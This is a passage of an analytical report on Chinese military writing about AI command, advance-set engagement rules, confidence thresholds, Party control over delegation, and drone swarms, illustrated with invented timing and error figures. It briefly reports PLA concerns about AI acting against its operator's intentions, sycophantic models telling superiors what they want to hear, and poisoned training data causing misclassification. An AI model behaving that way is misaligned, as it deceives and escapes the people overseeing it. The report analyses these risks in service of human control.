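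In June 2020, a writer in *PLA Daily* called time the only resource that both sides share equally and advised commanders to lengthen their preparations somewhat, whether their forces were stronger or weaker than the enemy's. The writer said that the choice between a long war and a quick one should depend on conditions at home, abroad and on the battlefield, and warned against pursuing a quick decision regardless of those conditions or delaying without good reason. Zhu and Cai similarly want commanders who can be fast or slow as the situation requires, and they write that detailed timing helps only if reconnaissance, decision, movement, strikes and supply stay in step.

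Mao's *On Protracted War* also separates the levels of war, calling for quick decisions in individual battles and campaigns but a long war overall, because time would favour the weaker side. The newspaper's own series includes a more recent case. The force with the 19-minute cycle helped to topple the Taliban government within weeks in 2001, but the Taliban could wait, so they did not have to compete on speed, and they returned to power 20 years later.

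### A launcher that stays for twelve minutes

The argument that people are the slowest part rests on the limits of attention. Zhang and Meng write that judgement becomes much less accurate once information exceeds what the brain can process. This fits an operator watching 25 radar tracks, but in many other cases the delay comes from messages waiting for attention at one headquarters after another.

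A fleeting target shows the difference. Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in 12 minutes. All figures here are illustrative. An analyst needs three minutes to identify the launcher, and software needs a few seconds, which the table counts as zero. A brigade officer takes two minutes to check the target and decide. A higher headquarters takes nine minutes: four before anyone opens the message, three to check for friendly aircraft and protected sites, and two to send the reply. The attacking missile needs one minute to launch and four to arrive.

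| Who identifies and who approves | Calculation (minutes) | Total | Hits within 12 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst; brigade and higher headquarters | 3 + 2 + 9 + 1 + 4 | 19 | No |
| Software; brigade and higher headquarters | 0 + 2 + 9 + 1 + 4 | 16 | No |
| Analyst; brigade officer only | 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Software; brigade officer only | 0 + 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Software; nobody during the attack | 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 5 | Yes |

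With AI alone, the force still strikes four minutes too late. Removing the higher headquarters solves the problem even without AI. Removing the brigade officer as well saves two more minutes, which matter only if the launcher leaves between five and seven minutes after the drone finds it. A loitering munition already circling nearby could save more than that without removing the officer, by cutting the flight to half a minute.

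If 40 launchers appear at once, one officer taking two minutes over each would need 80 minutes, which makes the argument for automatic fire much stronger. The case for removing people is therefore strongest when targets are numerous or gone within minutes, and weak when a force is slow because its approvals pass through too many offices.

Skipping the higher headquarters also means losing its checks for friendly aircraft and protected sites, which took three of its nine minutes. Someone could do much of that checking before the drone takes off, and the usual PLA answer to the tempo argument builds on this.

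### Rules written before the fight

That answer keeps people in control but moves their decision from the moment of firing to the writing of rules. The commander decides beforehand what the machines may attack and under what conditions, and the machines apply those decisions at their own speed. Sheng, Liang and Song proposed this in their November article, and Yang Lan's fixed aims with adjustable tactics are a milder version. The rules are of several kinds:

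- **Engagement rules** define what a weapon may attack, where and when. For the launcher, they might allow attacks on one type of vehicle, inside a box of 20 by 30 kilometres, until six in the evening, and never within 500 metres of a hospital.
- **Authorization limits** define how much a unit or system may do on its own, for example no more than six shots before it must ask again.
- **Confidence thresholds** return a case to a person when the software is not sure enough of what it sees.

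The limits can change. *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article on flexible command, recommends "dynamic authorization" (动态授权), provided that command remains centralized and unified. A headquarters could then widen a battery's authority during a salvo and narrow it afterwards. The same idea applies to human officers, whose freedom of action raises separate questions about the Party's control.

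*军规先于算法*, "Military rules before algorithms", published in *PLA Daily* on 1 October 2026, makes a broader argument for putting organization before software. It credits the effect of past weapons to the organization, tactics and command that armies built around them. By this reasoning, a force that buys fast software but keeps its old chain of approvals would identify a target instantly and still miss it, as in the table's second row. The historical argument is about reorganizing armies and does not settle who may approve an attack.

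Whoever sets a confidence threshold is deciding how many mistakes to accept. Suppose tests show that, at a given setting, the software identifies nine launchers in ten and mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher. In a desert with ten launchers and 100 trucks, it would attack nine launchers and one truck. Near a city with ten launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would attack nine launchers and ten trucks. More than half the vehicles it attacked would then be trucks, even though its error rate had not changed.

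A stricter setting might find only six launchers in ten but mistake only one truck in a thousand for a launcher. Near the city it would attack six launchers and one truck. Compared with the looser setting, nine more trucks would survive and three more launchers would escape, perhaps to fire on a Chinese base. Choosing between the settings is the value judgement that PLA authors reserve for people, and no commander has made it if an engineer chose the setting in a laboratory.

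### When a rule counts as a person's decision

Commanders gave orders in advance long before AI. Before going to bed, an officer might order a coastal battery to fire on any ship that enters a bay after midnight. If the battery sinks a ship at two in the morning, the officer clearly decided on the attack, even though the gunners chose the moment. Advocates of advance authorization can argue that replacing the gunners with software changes nothing important.

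Replacing gunners with software does change something, because gunners can notice what their order left out. They might see a red cross on the hull, or hear on the radio that the war has ended, and hold their fire. Software detects only what its designers equipped it to detect. People who write rules for machines therefore have to anticipate exceptions that they could leave to soldiers' common sense.

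A reasonable test is to show each attack afterwards to the person who wrote the rule, with only the information the system had, and ask whether the rule was meant to cover it. If the person says yes and can explain why, the system carried out a human decision. If the person never thought of such a case, they created the conditions for the attack but nobody decided on it, though they might still be responsible for it through carelessness.

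A "yes" is more likely when the rule covers a small area and a short time, and when its target category is hard to confuse with anything else. It is also more likely when the person who wrote the rule has seen the software tested in similar conditions, can cancel the rule, and hears quickly about relevant changes such as a ceasefire. A rule for a ship's gun far out at sea meets most of these conditions, since few objects there fly towards a warship at 900 metres a second. This helps the argument in PLA writings, because missile defence is also where people are slowest relative to the threat.

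The launcher near the city is a harder case. It may leave before anyone can approve an attack, but it drives on public roads among similar vehicles, and whoever wrote the rule could not have foreseen a bus stopping beside it. A commander could still accept the risk to whoever happens to be nearby, but that would be a decision about the level of risk in an area, and no person would have weighed the harm to the bus.

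The PLA authors quoted here do not propose such a test. The 3 December *PLA Daily* article on commanders and algorithms lists value judgement among human strengths. Advance authorization is compatible with that only if the people who write the rules make those judgements explicitly, for instance by choosing between nine launchers with ten trucks and six launchers with one truck.

### Doubts in the Chinese literature

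PLA authors themselves raise many objections to machine-speed decisions. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Decision-making was the most common application (40 articles), followed by uncrewed weapons (27), operations to influence people's thinking (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

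Many of the articles on decision-making predicted that AI would speed up commanders' decisions and so win the initiative. Some of the writers Takagi cites foresaw three phases. AI would first help people decide better, for example by finding similar battles in history, then draft whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Their evidence for the last phase included language models' high scores on the American bar exam and in a biology olympiad, from which they argued that AI could probably surpass most commanders. Exam scores are weak evidence for this, because exams don't test decisions against an opponent who is trying to mislead.

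Articles from the same year warned that a machine might act against its operator's intentions or fail because its training data were biased. They also warned that military operations might move too fast for political leaders to stop a crisis from escalating. Other writers pointed out that intercepted communications and reconnaissance data lack the labels that much machine learning needs, and that enemy camouflage mixes false data with true. Some doubted that, without quantum computers, a system could keep relearning within minutes or seconds, as the pace of battle would require. Some writers responded to the ethical dangers by calling for a human in the loop.

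One argument in the sample is that people will remain the "supreme rulers" of the battlefield until the technological singularity. This does not resolve the fear of a battlefield singularity, because software can be too fast for an operator to supervise long before it surpasses human intelligence.

Takagi concluded that the PLA is deeply aware of the dangers and limits of AI, and that it knows its reforms could be based on an overestimate. Takagi compares this possible mistake to that of the 1920s theorists who thought bombers alone could win wars. PLA writers continued anyway because they expected AI to create new forms of war in which current problems would disappear, as horse manure disappeared from London's streets when cars replaced carriages. Some problems do disappear with a new technology, but the analogy is no reason to think that mistaking trucks for launchers will be one of them,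 and a faster war leaves less time to catch that mistake.

Takagi's study gives counts for the applications but only "many" or "some" for the objections, so it cannot show whether the doubters are a large group. It covers one year of one newspaper. Takagi also wrongly states that Xi did not mention intelligentization at the 2017 Party Congress, although this does not affect the counts. The complaints about ChatGPT in the 2023 articles concern the software of that time, but deceptive data would still be a problem with a better model.

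Bresnick reached a similar conclusion from the 59 journal articles that discussed obstacles to military AI. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it. The Chinese experts worried about secure networks, communications in intense fighting, sensors, military data, testing, technical standards and the trustworthiness of AI. Bresnick contrasts these concerns with some American discussions of Chinese views.

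Several of those obstacles directly affect authority given in advance. Without good testing, a commander cannot know what a threshold will do, and without reliable communications nobody can cancel a rule after a ceasefire. But Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so the sample cannot show how common distrust is among Chinese experts. Bresnick also does not claim that the authors influence the PLA. Some of their misgivings are practical, since an untrustworthy weapon may also be ineffective. An author who objects only for that reason might welcome automatic fire once the weapon works.

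The *PLA Daily* essay of May 2020 on the dangers of military AI explains how failures could spread. Its writer noted that breaking into and sabotaging enemy systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on large data sets remain fragile when someone poisons the data. An enemy might corrupt the training images so that the software classes its launchers as trucks. The writer added that the battlefield becomes more complex when several parties deploy AI systems, and that conflicting interpretations make accidents more likely. One drone might mistake a bus for a launcher and share the report with 12 batteries, each of which fires because its rules treat a shared report as confirmation. An officer who had to approve the attack might stop the error. Models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which Sheng, Liang and Song warn about, make the problem worse because investigators could not easily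 tell which report to distrust.

The newspaper returned to the subject of uncertainty on 5 November with *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, which acknowledges that AI has greatly improved the breadth of sensing, the speed of computing and the precision of action, and has made the battlefield more transparent. In the launcher case, a commander would see a clear picture with a red box around a vehicle, but uncertainty could still remain in the training data, the threshold and the age of the map that marks the hospital.

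Zhang and Meng write that uncertainty grows markedly as the tempo of operations rises. This is a problem for advance authorization, though they do not apply the claim to that idea. A rule written in advance is partly a prediction about the situations in which it will apply, so a faster war would make such rules both more necessary and less reliable. Rules that expire sooner would help because they would reflect more recent information, but an officer who had to renew a rule every hour might soon do so without reading it.

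## Party command, junior officers and delegated authority

Rules written in advance give authority to the person or machine that applies them. That is awkward for the PLA, which is organized so that important decisions pass through the Communist Party. Foreign analysts therefore doubt that the Party would give junior officers much freedom, but they disagree about whether it would trust machines more.

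### How the Party commands a unit

The principle that the Party commands the gun (党指挥枪) goes back to 1929, when, as Wirth recounts, Mao first swore the officer corps to loyalty to the Party at Gutian. A brigade today has a military commander, a political commissar of equal standing, and a Party committee on which both sit. The committee decides major questions collectively, then the commander carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part. In the river crossing described earlier, the committee might decide whether the brigade should cross, while the commander planned the route and the commissar dealt with discipline and morale. The Party's rules have long allowed a commander to act first in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards.

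A company has a Party branch and a political instructor who serves alongside the commander. A platoon, usually led by a lieutenant, has no political officer of its own, so in a small, scattered unit the Party depends on the lieutenant having absorbed its wishes beforehand.

An article in War on the Rocks describes commissars as uniformed officers whose main job is to protect the Party's authority by overseeing indoctrination and appointments. Wirth adds that they used to be civilian overseers but now come from the PLA's own ranks and think of themselves as soldiers. Commanders and commissars are therefore less likely to quarrel than one would expect if commissars were Party spies in the headquarters.

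In 2017 the Party wrote the "chairman responsibility system" into its constitution, giving Xi authority over all major military decisions. Wirth argues that officers at every level respond by passing responsibility upwards. In Wirth's view, this obstructs mission command, which PLA doctrine prescribes and which means giving subordinates a goal and letting them choose the method. Wirth also reports that studying Xi's thought takes 20 to 40 per cent of working hours, depending on the post.

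In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of PLA weaknesses, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect dual command to cause disagreement and confusion in combat and to limit initiative. Their interviewees included American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese operators who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air and on land. Those encounters fell short of war, so they are limited evidence of how a commander and a commissar would behave under fire.

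The system also has defenders. According to Asia Times' *Questioning China's ability to fight* (2025), the Party sees political oversight as a strength because it prevents insubordination. T2COM's *PLAA Political Officers* (2025), a US Army paper, credits shared leadership with unity of purpose and quick responses to soldiers' problems, but suggests that American forces could exploit the divided command. *Should Modern Western Militaries* (2026) argues that Western forces might benefit from commissars who tied operations more closely to political goals. That benefit is greatest in campaign planning, because a commissar can do little for a platoon that has half a minute to choose a target.

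### A short leash or a trusted machine

One prediction is that the Party will tightly limit what machines can do on their own, because a leadership that makes a captain ask before attacking has even less reason to let software attack without asking. Timothy Heath of RAND, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, says that the PLA's approvals and top-down control could slow decisions in combat and give commanders little incentive to take initiative. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* offers some evidence about machines. It describes a program that leads simulated wars at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College and imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality. Its developers confine it to the laboratory, and Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces.

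Heath's point is about people, and the laboratory program takes the place of a senior commander, so Heath's point and the ban are both weak evidence about whether a missile battery may fire by itself. Lim's counts of *PLA Daily* articles also complicate the prediction, because articles that defend human command in operational terms outnumber those that appeal to Party control by well over 20 to one. If distrust of delegation were the main reason for keeping people in charge, one might expect the Party's own military newspaper to say so more often. But Lim warns that professional language can serve political purposes in the PLA, such as defending officers' standing against both algorithms and politicians.

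The opposite prediction is that leaders who doubt their officers will prefer machines that carry out central orders. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, makes a version of this argument. In Lim's summary, China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI decision aids to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The argument is about software that advises commanders, and applying it to weapons that fire by themselves requires a further inference.

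From 2015, Chinese leaders including Xi complained of "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August, according to Lim, only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector. M. Taylor Fravel, in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, writes that the purges reach far below the commission. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) adds a practical motive for using AI, describing AI wargames and predictive models as China's substitute for combat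 experience.

The five incapables reflect distrust of officers' competence, which better training or advice might fix. The purges mainly reflect concern about corruption and loyalty. Software would solve that problem only if it acted without a disloyal general instead of advising one.

Lim's main objection to the idea of machines as substitutes is that their data may be false. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news, and planning software would treat those reports as accurate. If a brigade reports 90 of its 100 vehicles ready when only 60 are, the software will plan a river crossing for 90. Disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against fabricated training results. *PLA Daily* used the term "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no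 article that connected officers' fear of the purges with the quality of military AI's data. Lim acknowledges that the newspaper could hardly print such an argument, so its absence doesn't show that officers have missed the problem.

The objection applies much less to weapons, because a battery's radar measures an incoming missile directly and does not rely on what the brigade has told its superiors. Distrust of officers would therefore be a better reason to automate a battery than a headquarters. Lim judges, however, that leaders seem most drawn to systems that would make up for commanders they no longer trust.

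### Kania's account of PLA command

In 2017, Elsa Kania forecast that the PLA might be readier than the US armed forces to take people out of the loop. *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025), written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, makes neither prediction outright but gives evidence for both.

Kania describes a unified, centralized approach to command at the strategic level and in coordinating joint operations, which suggests tight control. Kania also finds the PLA relatively pragmatic about human control, which suggests a willingness to trust machines. It looks for whatever gives an operational advantage and does not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. However, Kania notes that PLA leaders have tended to recognize the importance of people.

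The study also weakens the premise, shared by both predictions, that the Party will not trust junior officers. Kania writes that the PLA balances central command with the "subjective initiative" (主观能动性) of commanders on an uncertain battlefield, and that the theatre commands appear to be training for different degrees of control at different levels. The evidence includes a 2024 *PLA Daily* article on the initiative of frontline commanders and the newspaper's review of the first year of the joint operations guidelines. Both are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what its units do.

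Kania's account of the five incapables is more persuasive. PLA leaders responded with more realistic exercises against specialized opposing forces and efforts to improve lower-level commanders' decisions. The PLA was developing AI for wargames and decision support at the same time, so its leaders did not treat software as a reason to stop improving their officers. Kania reports that PLA commentaries still describe the problem as not fully resolved, but warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

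### The flexible-command articles of 2026

On 20 November the South China Morning Post reported that *PLA Daily* had published at least four articles since 30 July arguing for giving frontline units more freedom. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) summarizes the report and the articles.

The commentary of 30 July calls mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations" because dispersed units will sometimes receive no real-time orders and must decide for themselves while carrying out their superior's intent. A later article by two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute uses Ukraine's Delta battlefield software as its example.

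The most detailed proposal is Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin's 18 October article on flexible command. They argue that troops in recent conflicts missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They add that a large, fixed headquarters is easy to find and hit with long-range weapons, and that a unit which already holds authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is gone. Under their proposal, a frontline unit's authority would widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow once conditions settle, while strategic and campaign operations would stay centralized.

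Even if a unit's authority expands automatically, somebody or something has to decide that a threat is sudden enough. If the unit decides, a nervous lieutenant can enlarge his or her own authority by declaring an emergency. If headquarters decides, the unit has to ask during the emergency, which causes the delay that Shi and Zhao want to remove, and jamming may block the request. If software decides, an algorithm determines how much authority the lieutenant has. The same problem arises when the threat passes, because a unit that has lost contact cannot learn that its authority has narrowed. A time limit would help, but the authority could then expire in the middle of an attack.

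The proposal is less radical than it sounds because the Party already allows commanders to act first and explain later in emergencies, at least on paper. Shi and Zhao would fix the scope of that freedom before an emergency begins, so that a cautious officer who used it would have less to fear when explaining the decision afterwards. Officers who have watched a purge could value that protection more than the extra minutes.

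American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers decide, according to DroneXL. Heath's remarks and the CSIS study give reasons for this doubt. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets not planned in advance. This is the task Shi and Zhao have in mind. Jones and colleagues also recommend that the United States attack PLA networks in wartime to create uncertainty and set commanders against commissars. If the PLA expects such attacks, it has a strong reason to give units authority before the links fail.

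Other analysts see signs of real change. A RAND report, as summarized by the Royal Australian Air Force, warns that the PLA may be moving towards mission command, which would make strikes on its headquarters less effective. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes a growing emphasis on the autonomy of frontline commanders since the purges. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues against the broader view that Party control leaves the PLA unable to fight.

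The *PLA Daily* articles cannot settle this. They are signed contributions, and four in under four months is few for a newspaper that writes about AI so often. Shi and Zhao's complaint about slow approvals is also formally about recent conflicts, in which the PLA did not fight. Still, the newspaper has repeatedly printed calls for delegation during a purge, so the subject is clearly permissible. Better evidence would be an exercise in which a junior officer made a mistaken attack without seeking approval and kept his or her post.

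### Authority for a lieutenant or an algorithm

Suppose a lieutenant on an island commands a dozen loitering munitions, and jamming has cut the link to headquarters. The lieutenant's orders are to attack landing craft inside a four-by-four-kilometre zone until noon. At 11:40 a group of landing craft appears one kilometre outside the zone and heads for an undefended beach.

If enemy landing craft approach an island outside the zone a lieutenant has been ordered to defend, a lieutenant trained in mission command attacks them, knowing that the purpose of the order is to keep the enemy off the island. One trained to wait for approval watches them land. Software that follows the order exactly also lets them land. It would attack faster than either lieutenant inside the zone, but it has no more discretion than the one who waits for approval.

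This is why the Party could give an algorithm authority that it denies a lieutenant. Headquarters can let a machine fire within limits it has set without trusting anyone's judgement at the front. Yuan Yun and colleagues' 2019 proposal to put AI in command of missile defence comes close to this. Automating a battery in this way can centralize command, because the staff who set its limits in effect take the decision away from the officer beside it.

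The bargain fails if the PLA wants the software to do what the first lieutenant did. A system that attacked outside the zone would have to interpret its commander's purpose, and the Party would have to judge whether it had understood, as it does with people. That might be harder with a machine. A superior can talk to a lieutenant and watch how he or she handles several exercises, but software can pass the same exercises and still misinterpret a situation that none of them included. The *PLA Daily* warning about sycophantic AI also suggests that some models would tailor their output to what a superior seemed to want to hear, a fault the Party already finds in frightened officers.

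Software has no career, faction or family to divide its loyalty, and no conscience that would lead it to refuse an order, which a Party that sent troops against protesters in 1989 might count as an advantage. But anyone with access to its settings can change what it does. Headquarters could change the limits on 500 automated batteries overnight, much faster than it could persuade 500 lieutenants. A hacker or disloyal engineer with the same access could do it just as quickly. An accidental error would also spread to all the batteries, while 500 lieutenants would at least make different mistakes. If the Party automated its batteries, its commissars would need to watch the people who write the updates at least as closely as the officers in the field.

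In a crisis, before any fighting has begun, the Party would have good reason to make both the lieutenant and the algorithm wait for permission to attack. If the vessels off the beach belonged to a foreign coast guard, a single attack could commit China to a war that Xi had not chosen.

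## Drone swarms and the person who commands them

A lieutenant with a dozen loitering munitions can still make decisions about each one. This year Chinese state television has shown one operator in charge of 96 drones and one soldier in charge of more than 200. At those numbers a person can command only the group, while software determines what each drone does. Human control then depends on how much the person knows about the targets and on whether an order to stop would reach the drones.

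### What makes many drones a swarm

A swarm (集群, or 蜂群, "bee swarm") consists of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group. If 100 pilots each fly a drone into the same village, the drones are not a swarm, because they exchange nothing and any coordination happens between the pilots. A light show is not a swarm either. One technician may launch 1,000 drones, but a programmer has fixed every path beforehand and no drone reacts to its neighbours. If one fails, it leaves a gap in the picture, whereas in a swarm another drone would detect the loss and move over.

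马 (2018), in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, a report for the newspaper *Global Times*, contrasted consumer drones that "pose in the air" with the entrants to a contest run by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. The rules barred human intervention from take-off to landing. They also barred satellite positioning, so the drones had to sense their surroundings for themselves. In one event the drones searched an area for targets and had to tell real ones from false ones without human help. A team lost points for hitting a false target. The winning techniques would get priority in Chinese air force projects.

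Many so-called swarms would fail that test. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes current technology as mostly "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation, in which one person runs several drones that do not react collectively to new situations. Chinese journalists use the word loosely too. In August *Science and Technology Daily* put "drone swarm plus armoured vehicles" in the headline of a report on an army exercise. On the order of the commander, a political instructor, several drones with explosive charges dived on obstacles and others laid smoke. The report doesn't indicate that the drones coordinated with one another, and a few pilots in radio contact could have done the same.

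A drone outside a swarm can also choose its own target. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a small Chinese firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a small attack quadcopter.

### Central, distributed and mixed control

Suppose 48 drones search 48 square kilometres for air-defence launchers. Under central control, one computer, usually in a command vehicle, receives every drone's reports and sends each drone its route and target. A person at that computer can see the whole plan, approve targets on one screen and stop the attack with one order. But a drone that loses its radio link has only its last instruction to follow, and an enemy who destroys the command vehicle may disable all 48.

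Under distributed control, each drone follows the same rules and exchanges messages with those nearby, with no computer in charge. Engineers often use a kind of auction. When one drone finds a launcher, each drone in range scores the attack by the distance, the energy needed and the other work it would have to neglect, and the one with the lowest score takes the job. A drone two kilometres away is chosen over one five kilometres away, unless its battery is nearly flat. A person sets the task, the area and the rules, and the drones can finish without the command vehicle. If a person has to approve targets, however, the swarm must send pictures back and wait for a reply. A stop order has to pass from drone to drone and may not reach them all.

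Most practical designs mix the two. The command vehicle might divide the 48 drones into six groups of eight and give each group an area, letting the drones in each group divide the targets among themselves. An operator can then deal with six lead drones instead of all 48, but relies on each lead drone's summary of what its group has found. If the link fails, the groups continue separately.

Whether control of a swarm is central or distributed does not determine who approves an attack. A central computer can assign all 48 drones to targets without showing anyone the list, and engineers can program a distributed swarm to circle until a person confirms each target.

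Distributed control makes a swarm harder to test. The swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions and may not appear in any single drone, so testing one drone 1,000 times does not establish what 48 will do together. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed Chinese and foreign methods for testing uncrewed swarms and found unclear measures, vague standards and outdated techniques. They submitted the paper two years before it was published, so testing may have improved since.

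### What Chinese authors leave to the person

Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng made the most forceful recent argument for independent swarms in a *PLA Daily* article of 29 October 2026 on "uncrewed precision destruction operations" (无人精确毁伤作战). They argue that the traditional "human-led" attack, which proceeds step by step along a single chain, can no longer keep up. They want a network of cheap, expendable drones that can attack from many directions. When the enemy destroys some drones or cuts a link, the others should fill the gaps, reorganize and keep fighting.

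Wang and Yan also want to "reduce dependence on instructions from the rear" (降低后方指令依赖) and strengthen the swarm's own ability to judge, assign targets and attack. "The rear" could mean a distant headquarters, in which case an officer at the front could still approve targets, much as Shi and Zhao proposed in their article on flexible command. But Wang and Yan mention no such officer, and they describe the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage without a step at which anyone approves the attack.

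The omission is more serious because the proposed targets include command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's "war potential" (战争潜力), a term that can cover industry and energy supplies. Striking a power station raises many more questions about civilians than striking a radar in a field. As a signed article, the paper is poor evidence of how any unit will use its drones.

Other PLA writers do give people a role, but far from the moment of attack. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarizes a *PLA Daily* article of 17 March that proposes winning by numbers. The article bases its proposal on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era that makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its number of units. By this law, 100 drones are four times as strong as 50 similar ones. In a fight to the end, they would destroy all 50 and have about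 87 left (√(100² − 50²) ≈ 87).

The square law holds only if every unit can attack at once and switch to a new target as soon as the old one is gone. An operator who must approve each target breaks that condition. If the operator can approve four targets a minute, the swarm can attack at most four a minute whether it has 50 drones or 500, and the extra drones only replace losses. Anyone who wants the square law's benefit therefore has a strong motive to drop individual approval.

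According to McCauley, the writers still consider people critical for strategic judgement, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. McCauley infers that this reliance on human control could reduce the impact of autonomous systems. That seems doubtful, because none of these tasks includes approving targets. A commander could plan the objective, let the swarm attack for hours without approving any target, and still fill the role the article describes for people.

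Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, of the National Defense University, forecast in January that "discovery means destruction" (发现即摧毁) would become normal in war. Taken literally, this would leave no time to approve a strike. Their examples are foreign, including a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled 100 drones, so the forecast concerns war in general, not a Chinese plan.

### What CETC considers a good swarm

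CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published its own assessment on 6 September 2026. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that the institute warned readers against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together and named five capabilities that matter in battle:

| Capability | What CETC considers mature | What it considers unfinished |
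|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of one drone type recover by themselves from losses and jamming | Mixed swarms across air, land and sea under heavy jamming |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their data to sort targets and see through camouflage | Small targets against a cluttered background |
| Planning and decision-making | Fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
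| Mission execution | Reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment in one sequence | Working with ships, vehicles and other services |
| Learning | Improvement through trial and error and simulated opponents | Learning by itself during operations |

CETC's admissions are more informative than its claims, because it sells swarms and has no obvious reason to invent weaknesses. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype in the industry. Its claims need more caution, since in April 2023 a writer in *PLA Daily* (2023) still described uncrewed combat platforms as having little intelligence and little autonomy. The technology could have made real progress in three years, but CETC's claims are a manufacturer's assessment, not the result of an independent test.

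The weakness with small targets matters for human control. A person walking beside a truck is presumably a small target against a cluttered background, so a swarm could reliably find the truck but miss the person. An operator with a clear picture might notice the person, which is a practical reason to keep an operator involved. But the five capabilities, like the autonomy scales, do not cover whether an operator can approve a target or stop an attack.

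### The Atlas demonstration

CETC's best-known swarm is Atlas, which the state broadcaster, CCTV, showed in operation on 25 March 2026. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) lists a command vehicle, a support vehicle and the Swarm-2, which carries and launches the drones. A Swarm-2 holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in about two minutes and 20 seconds. One operator can control up to 96 drones, the load of two Swarm-2s. Crews can choose the order of launch, for example sending reconnaissance drones first or jamming drones ahead of the attack drones.

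For the demonstration, the staff set up three similar-looking targets on a test range. The system picked out the one representing a command vehicle, and a drone struck it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and added, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike."

Judging by Zhang's words, software selected the target, or at least CETC wants viewers to think so. It is unclear who authorized the strike. The "we" may refer to an operator who checked the choice and pressed a button, or it may be a presenter's way of describing what the machine was about to do. Either way, the staff knew the target before the drone hit it, so someone might have been able to stop the strike.

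The test was easy. A random guess among three targets would succeed one time in three, so a single hit is weak evidence of reliable identification. The range apparently had no buses, ambulances or Chinese vehicles that could be mistaken for the target.

The broadcaster's Chinese text compares the operator to someone holding nearly 100 kites on one string. The comparison fits an operator who steers the whole group rather than individual drones. It fits less well if the drones lose their signal, because a kite falls when its string breaks. In a state television video quoted by Hosford, CETC engineers said that the drones "still know how to complete the mission together" with no signal.

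The National University of Defense Technology has shown an even larger ratio of drones to operators. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, describe a test shown on state television on 20 January in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Algorithms allocated the tasks, and drones switched between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. Tom's Hardware reported that these drones, too, could cooperate after losing contact with the operator. Both demonstrations show that one person can launch and direct a large group of drones, but not that one person can judge many targets.

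### Forty targets in two minutes

An operator's exhaustion depends on the number of decisions per minute, not the number of drones. Ninety-six drones attacking one command vehicle require one decision, so the Atlas demonstration did not test the operator's attention. A search that finds many targets at once would test it.

Suppose a swarm finds 40 vehicles that its software classes as military, and they will scatter in two minutes. An operator needs 15 seconds to study one picture, compare the position with a map of friendly troops and protected sites, and decide. All the numbers are invented. The number of operators needed is:

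operators = targets × seconds per check ÷ seconds available = 40 × 15 ÷ 120 = 5

One operator can check eight vehicles, and the other 32 escape. If the army will not pay for four more operators, something else has to change:

| What one operator approves | Decisions | Time for each | Vehicles attacked without a careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle, after a careful check | 8 | 15 seconds | None, but 32 escape |
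| Each vehicle, at a glance | 40 | 3 seconds | 40 |
| Four groups of ten, checking two vehicles in each | 4 | 30 seconds | 32 |
| One area, before the search | 1 | As long as the operator likes | 40 |

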